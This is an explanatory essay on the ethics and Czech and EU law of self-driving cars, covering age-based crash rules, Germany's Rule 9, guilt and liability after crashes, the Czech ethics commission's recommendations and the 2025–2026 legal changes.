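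An Epicurean can answer that the patient, unlike the dead, still exists. But the Epicurean view that death does not harm the person who dies has consequences well beyond the argument about age. It would give a car that minimises harm to potential victims a reason to kill one pedestrian painlessly rather than break another's leg. Hardly anyone would accept such a car, so this objection gives a regulator little reason to ignore age in particular.

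If the badness of a death depends only on the good years lost, a newborn's death is the worst of all. Many people disagree, partly because an older child already has plans and attachments. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan has proposed discounting the loss when a person's psychological connection to their own future is weak, as a baby's is. Death would then be worst somewhere later in childhood or youth, which contradicts the claim that the younger person always loses more. This change would hardly affect the choice between a 10-year-old and an 80-year-old, and a car could avoid the problem by treating all children alike.

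### Equal worth and unequal loss

Another objection is that all people have equal moral worth, so nobody may compare their lives. As it stands, this confuses a person's worth with the size of a loss. A thief who takes a month's wages from one person and a day's wages from another harms the first more, even though both people matter equally. Comparisons of years lost are also common in public health. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) notes that road crashes are the leading cause of death among children, teenagers and young adults. It argues that if how bad a death is depends partly on expected life years, this is plausibly a reason for greater moral concern about these deaths.

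A better version of the objection is that murdering an 80-year-old is as serious a wrong as murdering a 30-year-old, even though the victim loses fewer years. Everyone seems to have the same claim not to be killed, regardless of age. Černý's conclusion can still hold, because in his case one person will die whatever the car does. Since the two people's claims are equal, the difference in how many years they would lose might break the tie.

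The argument becomes much less attractive if years are added up across people. *Ethical Implications of Social Internet of Vehicles Systems* suggests measuring crashes in disability-adjusted life years, a health statistic that adds the years people lose by dying early to those they lose through disability. With the rough figures above, eight people aged 80 have 64 years left between them and one child of 10 has 70. A car that minimised lost years would therefore kill all eight to save the child, and few people would want such a car on the road. Černý's conclusion doesn't require this, since it compares one death with another. Using age to decide between equal numbers of deaths is easier to defend than adding up the years lost.

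### Judging people by averages

Using age even as a tie-breaker treats an individual as a typical member of a group. The woman of 80 may live to 100, and the car cannot predict that. Women live longer than men in nearly every country, and rich people live longer than poor people. If age is relevant because it is statistically linked to remaining years of life, sex and income would seem to be relevant too. In a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, Lin thought that choosing by age in a crash "would seem to be the same evil" as choosing by race, religion or sex, whatever reasons one could invent for it.

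The best reply is that everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. A rule that favours the young protects each person for decades before it puts them at a disadvantage, whereas a rule that favours women never protects a man. The difference in expected years of life is also far larger between a child and an old person than between the sexes. These points distinguish age from the other traits fairly well. The reply is weaker for people who are already old when the rule is introduced, because they would be disadvantaged without ever having had its protection.

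They would face that disadvantage everywhere at once, since every car with the same program would make the same choice. The legal scholar Liu argues that applying one crash rule across whole fleets can produce structural discrimination. Černý raised the same worry in 2018, when he spoke of cars discriminating systematically. The worry remains even if no single choice is direct discrimination.

Davnall objects that cars cannot reliably judge a stranger's age by sight. Telling a child from an adult is easier than telling 50 from 60, but software that relies on height may mistake a short or crouching adult for a child. This is another reason for using only very large differences in age.

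No published reply to the chapter seems to exist, so how Černý would answer a sustained critic on these points remains unknown.

### The German rule

Germany took the opposite course in 2017, when an ethics commission appointed by its transport minister produced twenty rules for automated driving. Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

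The 2021 act on autonomous driving turned part of this into law. A car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid harming one life or another, it must not apply "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The legislature left out the ban on offsetting victims, and the act neither requires nor forbids saving the larger number.

The commission appealed to human dignity, which the German constitution declares inviolable, and to a constitutional court judgment about hijacked aircraft. The court had held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them merely as a means. That reasoning applies better to the passengers of a hijacked plane than to the woman and the child. Both of them will be hit if the car only brakes, and swerving towards one does not use that person as a means of saving the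 other. The ban on using age therefore needs a further reason, probably that the state should not rank its citizens' lives at all.

The commission's members could not agree on a single explanation of Rule 9. They considered an argument that programming cars to minimise the number of victims is in everyone's interest before an accident happens, provided it reduces the risk to every road user equally. An age rule fails that condition, at least at any given moment, because it moves risk from the young to the old. A defender of Černý could compare risks over whole lifetimes instead, but would still have to justify the rule to today's 80-year-olds, who would bear the added risk without having benefited from the rule when they were young.

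One criticism of the German rule is that it removes a reason for choosing without supplying another. In the case of the woman and the child, the car has to swerve one way or the other, and the act does not specify which. The car could choose at random, which would give each an equal chance of being spared. On the figures used above, a random choice loses 39 years of life on average, compared with 8 if the car always spares the child. That is a large loss in a single accident, but the total across a whole country would be tiny because, as Wiedermann told Černoch and Matušková, such accidents are extremely rare. A legislator could reasonably accept that loss to assure older people that no car will ever be programmed to value their lives less.

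The scope of the ban is also unclear. A car that uses age to predict who would survive makes a distinction based on age, which Rule 9 forbids. It is harder to say whether this is also "weighting" people under the act, because the car may give every life equal value and use age only to estimate each person's risk.

Bracanović argues that settings based only on numbers ignore significant differences between passengers and pedestrians, and so violate the principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. But he also rejects adding personal qualities to the calculation. He does not expect any setting to be generally acceptable and would rather see technology reduce deaths.

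The Czech philosopher Miroslav Vacura criticises the German rules in *Etické otázky provozu autonomních vozidel ve středoevropském kontextu* ("Ethical questions of operating autonomous vehicles in the Central European context"). He thinks they rest on Kant's ethics, in which each person is an end in themselves, and that the commission should have said so, because people may accept or reject the whole system on that ground. He also objects to refusing a licence to cars that are only as safe as human drivers, since they could give disabled people independent mobility. He mentions the ban on distinguishing by age but does not criticise it. His first objection still applies to the ban, because readers who do not share Kant's ethics should be given another reason for it.

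Černý's chapter is the more direct challenge, although its stated conclusion does not mention a need to change any law. *Etická doporučení pro provoz propojených a autonomních vozidel* (2021), by Etická komise, the Czech commission he chaired, includes the principle that self-driving cars must not benefit one group through discrimination against others. The chapter's argument would also let him accept this principle and still hold that age may sometimes count.

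## Responsibility, liability and Czech regulation

Self-driving cars will sometimes hurt people, whatever rules they follow, and people will want to know who is responsible. They may be asking who deserves blame, which is moral responsibility, or who must pay or accept a penalty, which is legal liability. The law sometimes holds people liable even though they did nothing wrong. Guilt is different from both, because people can feel it without being morally responsible or legally liable.

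### Guilt without control

In their essay on lost agency, Kopecký and Jirout Košová focus mainly on guilt and blame. They point out that ordinary driving is full of small moral choices, such as whether to keep to the speed limit or drive after drinking. A self-driving car removes these choices because it always follows the regulations. They compare the car to a pill that would stop anyone who took it from behaving immorally. The former driver no longer controls what happens but may still feel guilty if the car injures someone. The driver is not replaced by another moral agent, a being that can rightly be held responsible for what it does.

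They cite two experiments on blame. McManus and Rutchick asked people how much blame or credit a car's occupant deserved after a trolley-like crash. The occupant received the most when driving manually and the least when the manufacturer had fixed the software's behaviour. Bennett and colleagues also found that blame shifted towards the manufacturer and others as automation increased, but participants always assigned some to the "driver". Both experiments measured how onlookers assign blame, so they make it plausible that occupants would blame themselves too, but do not show it.

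Such guilt may not be a mistake. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and we would think less of him if he did not. An owner whose car kills someone might reasonably feel something similar.

### Attendants, rented cars and companies

Kopecký and Jirout Košová's main analogy is the attendant who reassured passengers in automatic lifts just by pressing the button. They think people want to be able to point to a real person who bears the responsibility. They also mention that passengers may have thought a human could keep the situation under control, but they consider this less important. The lift story alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

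One of their proposals is to put an attendant in the driver's position until society gets used to the technology. The attendant would have no real responsibility, so their presence would only make passengers feel better. The public might also unfairly blame the attendant for a crash that nobody in the vehicle could have prevented. An attendant with a working brake and enough time to use it would bear some real responsibility, but every trip would then need a trained employee.

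They also propose replacing private ownership with short-term rental, car sharing or public transport. People who leave their cars at home and take the bus give up control without much difficulty, partly because the bus has a driver and partly because they do not own it. People who rent a self-driving car would not own it either. Renting would also shift some responsibility to the rental company. An owner who neglects maintenance or refuses a safety update is at fault, but in a rental scheme those duties pass to the company. However, a customer who deliberately rents a car that protects its passengers no matter how much it harms others has made the same moral choice as someone who buys one.

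The company running the cars could then serve as a "fictional" moral agent, and perhaps one day a sufficiently sophisticated machine could too. A company can pay compensation and change its procedures, but philosophers disagree about whether it can be morally responsible in its own right, apart from the people who work for it. It may also be running software that it did not write and cannot inspect. Kopecký and Jirout Košová think that placing guilt and responsibility on the operator also settles whether the state, the manufacturer or the developers should regulate the software. That does not follow, because deciding who is responsible for a crash does not determine who should have set the rules beforehand. They want to test their proposals with questionnaires, which could show whether people accept an arrangement but not whether it assigns responsibility correctly.

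### Who pays after a crash

In a 2021 article in the Czech law journal *Právník*, Ján Matejka and colleagues argued that liability should depend on who can control the risk. This group of legal scholars is connected to the centre but not part of it. In a related article on the duty to prevent harm, Fialová and Krausová give their affiliation as the Institute of State and Law, one of the centre's founders. The group also published a book, *Odpovědnost za škodu z provozu autonomních vozidel* (Fialová, Matejka and colleagues, 2022), and a practical guide to current law, *Certifikovaná metodika pro posouzení odpovědnosti za škodu způsobenou provozem autonomních vozidel* (Matejka, Fialová and colleagues). The Technology Agency supported the guide through a project on civil liability for damage caused by self-driving cars.

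Who controls the risk depends on how much the car does by itself. The engineering standard SAE J3016 distinguishes six levels:

- **Level 0:** the person does all the driving.
- **Level 1:** the system helps with either speed or steering.
- **Level 2:** it helps with both, but the driver must watch constantly.
- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in defined conditions, such as on a motorway, and the driver must take over when asked.
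- **Level 4:** the car drives itself in defined conditions and does not rely on a person to take over.
- **Level 5:** the car can drive itself anywhere and may have no steering wheel or pedals.

Suppose a level 3 car is driving itself on a Czech motorway when it reaches new roadworks. They are missing from its map, and the warning signs are badly placed. The car fails to change lanes and injures a road worker.

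The **operator**, usually the car's owner, has to compensate the worker regardless of fault (strict liability) under section 2927 of the Civil Code. The worker has to prove only that an event arising from the special nature of operating a vehicle caused the harm. The operator cannot escape liability if the cause lay in the operation of the vehicle, which would normally include a software failure. In practice, the compulsory motor insurance would most likely pay.

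The driver did not cause the crash if the system was in control and gave no warning. Žolnerčíková argues that proof of causation in such cases should logically not concern the driver, although in law it traditionally means linking a driver's conduct to the harm. The driver would be at fault if the car had prompted them in good time to take over and they had kept watching a film.

The **manufacturer** may be liable if the car was defective, for instance because its software should have recognised the signs but didn't. The insurer could then try to recover its money from the manufacturer. But in *Autonomní mobilita optikou české legislativy* (epravo.cz, 2026), the lawyers Jan Fical and Adéla Bušová expect that only a qualified specialist will be able to judge whether such a system worked properly, which makes the claim difficult to prove.

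The road owner or administrator might be held responsible for the misplaced signs, and the data provider for the outdated map. Fical and Bušová raise both possibilities but leave them open. If liability depends on control, each should bear the part of the risk it could have prevented, so someone would have to establish whether correctly placed signs or a current map would have stopped the car in time.

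The operator pays first despite controlling neither the software nor the roadworks, which seems at odds with that principle. But the operator decides to put the car on the road and must insure it, and the worker is paid without waiting for experts to settle the cause. Control matters later, when the insurer decides whom to pursue. If proving a defect costs more than the insurer could recover, it will not pursue anyone. Car owners' premiums will then cover the manufacturer's mistakes, and the manufacturer will have less reason to correct them.

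### The ministry's ethics commission

The Transport Ministry set up an ethics commission in March 2020 to advise it on introducing self-driving cars. The centre had asked for such a group in an earlier policy paper. Černý chaired the commission, and three of his colleagues from the centre sat on it. The other nine members included lawyers and engineers, among them employees of the carmaker Škoda Auto and the testing company TÜV SÜD. The deputy chairman, Petr Zámečník, came from the Transport Research Centre, which received the ministry's grant for the project. The commission's report of May 2021 is therefore a joint text by people from several professions, not a statement of the centre's philosophy.

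Etická komise, to use the commission's Czech name, based the report on principlism, an approach that weighs several principles of a given field instead of deriving answers from one general theory. It began in medical ethics. The commission chose seven principles:

1. non-maleficence, or not intentionally causing harm;
2. beneficence, or doing good;
3. the dignity of every person;
4. autonomy, including privacy;
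5. justice, or sharing benefits and burdens fairly;
6. inclusiveness, especially towards disadvantaged groups;
7. responsibility, both for preventing harm and for what has already happened.

These principles can conflict, and the commission wrote that resolving such conflicts would require a method for weighing them, but it did not supply one. It gave all its ethical recommendations equal weight and wanted further ethical analysis to settle conflicts case by case. This is hard to reconcile with its own call for clear standards and an easily understood hierarchy.

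The report contains 21 recommendations:

| Group | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Ethical (6) | wider planning of mobility; ethical monitoring; public health and safety; data; the environment; a culture of responsibility |
| Legal (6) | keeping the law up to date; traffic rules; privacy; liability; compulsory insurance; criminal law |
| Technical (9) | coordinating research; roads that meet their own standards; a methodology; compliance with the law; drivers' skills; trust between driver and car; testing; interaction with other drivers; a consumer handbook |

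Much of the ethical part concerns social effects rather than crashes. The commission warned that if cyclists proved too unpredictable for the software, lobbyists might press for a ban on cycling. It recommended starting with farm machinery and lorries, where it expected large benefits and little disruption. Much like Hříbek, it wanted to judge cars by their effect on the whole city. It doubted that they would automatically help the environment, because cheaper individual travel could draw people away from public transport.

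The commission prioritized prevention over blame. It recommended certified ethics courses for managers and development teams, and rewards for those who take their duties seriously. This partly fills the gap that Kopecký and Jirout Košová describe, because designers and managers are moral agents with time to think before a crash. But courses will not establish which of them was responsible for a particular decision, so a company would also have to record who approved what.

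### Less harm than human drivers

The legal recommendations rest on three principles. Self-driving cars are acceptable only if they will clearly cause less overall harm than human drivers, above all to life and health. Protecting human life and health always matters more than preventing material damage. And the use of the cars must leave people's privacy sufficiently protected.

The requirement of less overall harm is demanding, because a car exactly as safe as a human driver would fail it. Vacura raised the same objection to the German rules. The requirement could also allow a car that greatly reduced deaths among passengers but slightly increased them among pedestrians. The commission partly addressed this problem by adding that safety must stay the same or improve for all road users.

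Checking that requirement is difficult. The commission estimated that crash analysis covers only about 0.00004 per cent of the distance people travel by road. The studies show what drivers did wrong in crashes but not how often drivers prevented them. To measure the real effect, the commission wanted an independent body to collect the basic data, so that manufacturers would not be judging their own products.

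On civil liability, the commission recommended clear and fair rules but saw no need for fundamental change. It thought strict liability combined with compulsory insurance could cover self-driving cars for now, though adjustments might be needed for cases where the operator seeks to recover money from others or an information system the car depends on fails. It noted that theories of strict liability for AI draw on the economic idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. This is close to Matejka and colleagues' criterion of control, although the party with the most control is not always the cheapest cost avoider.

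### Surveys instead of a collision rule

The report has little on trolley cases, even though its chairman had written about them at length. In the commentary on mobility, the commission mentioned the choice between hitting a pensioner and hitting a mother with a pram. It considered such discussions important but expected only more general principles to last. Under public health, it observed that collision dilemmas usually have no clearly accepted solution and recommended reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People using it compare their general principles with judgments about particular cases and revise both until they fit together.

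The commission hoped this would lead to solutions that are socially acceptable and economically advantageous for the parties involved. But reflective equilibrium is a way of justifying moral judgments, and a company's profit is no evidence that a judgment is right. The method also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since one group might conclude that cars should minimise deaths and another that they should never swerve into anyone who was not already in danger.

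Surveys would provide part of the material for this process. The commission wanted to track public attitudes at least once a year and repeat research on moral intuitions at least every three years. It cited a 2019 Czech survey, which found intuitions broadly like those in other countries but possible opposition to some rules for distributing harm. It recommended asking people to choose from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without considering how they personally would benefit. That would address the gap between private and public preferences in the survey by Kopecky and colleagues.

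The German commission, by contrast, prohibited distinctions by age and other personal features. The Czech commission came closest to a collision rule when it ranked life and health above property. Under that ranking, a car that must either hit a parked van or injure a cyclist should hit the van. But the commission gave no rule for choosing between two people, or between several injuries and one death.

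### What changed in 2026

The Czech Republic has allowed level 3 cars to drive themselves on its roads since 1 January 2026. The rules are part of a law of 9 April 2025, Sbírka zákonů's *Zákon č. 130/2025 Sb* (2025), which also covers on-demand buses and a new road transport inspectorate. Slides from the Transport Ministry (Ministerstvo dopravy) list the rules for automated vehicles among the amendments it supported while the bill was before parliament.

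According to epravo.cz, the person in the driver's seat is still legally the driver but is not liable for breaking traffic rules while the car is responsible for following them. The driver must stay ready to take over and do so promptly when asked. They must also give the police the data showing whether they or the car was driving. If they refuse, the law presumes that they were driving, though they can rebut this. The operator is not liable for a traffic offence if it proves that the car was in control, but it still has civil liability for damage under section 2927.

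If a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the law excuses both the driver and the operator, and epravo.cz doesn't mention anyone else who is responsible for the offence. This is a legal version of the missing agent in Kopecký and Jirout Košová's essay. There may be no one to fine, although the victim of a crash can still claim compensation.

Evidence of whether the automated system was on may also disappear. The ordinary crash recorder does not store it, and the separate device that stores it overwrites its oldest entries when the memory is full. In March 2026 Czech law still did not regulate access to these records, so Fical and Bušová advised anyone involved in a crash to secure the data quickly. The commission had wanted the law to limit how long companies could keep personal data, for example to six months. Crash victims also need a minimum retention period, because losing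 a record within weeks may ruin their claim, even though it protects privacy.

The amendment matches the commission's position in changing drivers' duties, dealing with one level of automation first, providing for driving data and leaving strict liability in place. Tereza Čížková, the ministry's expert guarantor for the commission, also later explained the amendment's benefits to CNN Prima News. But these connections do not show that the commission's report caused the change. The ministry had informally discussed an amendment inspired by German law in 2018, before the commission existed, and epravo.cz traces the new rules to UN and EU regulation without mentioning the commission.

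The ministry discussed the changes beforehand with the car industry, insurers and the police. The commission had recommended working with insurers but also criticised how often private companies help to write the technical and approval rules that apply to them. The new driving rules do not create the independent monitoring or regular surveys the commission wanted. Ministerstvo dopravy has reported that a planned platform for cybersecurity in automated transport does not yet exist.

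The accounts of the amendment describe no collision rule either. A national rule would be hard to impose on these cars because manufacturers get them approved under Europe-wide standards. Level 4 will make the question more pressing, since a person can no longer be relied on to take over. Manufacturers can already get level 4 vehicles approved, but only in limited numbers.

### The new EU directive

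The new EU Product Liability Directive should make it easier to hold manufacturers liable. Under the older rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that a defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. This defence suits a mechanical part better than software that changes with every update. According to danovky.cz, the directive restricts the defence where the defect results from circumstances within the manufacturer's control. It also treats software as a product and allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect if the claimant has shown that it is likely.

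In the motorway crash, these rules would help with a claim over faulty software. They could also cover the outdated map, because the directive treats some digital services built into a product, such as a continuous supply of traffic data, as components of it.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law. In early December it was unclear whether the Czech Republic would meet the deadline. A delay would matter because a person generally cannot rely directly on an unimplemented directive against a private company. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules will still govern most cars on the road for years.

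The directive may also bring back the question the commission left open. In its recommendation on insurance, the commission mentioned a car that deliberately "sacrifices" its occupants to protect other road users, so that the harm comes from the car's settings rather than a malfunction. Strict liability offers little help if the injured occupant is also the owner, because that person is the operator who would have to pay. A claim against the manufacturer would require a defect, which under the directive means that the car lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Because the law has no collision rule, a judge would have to decide after the crash what the car should have done.
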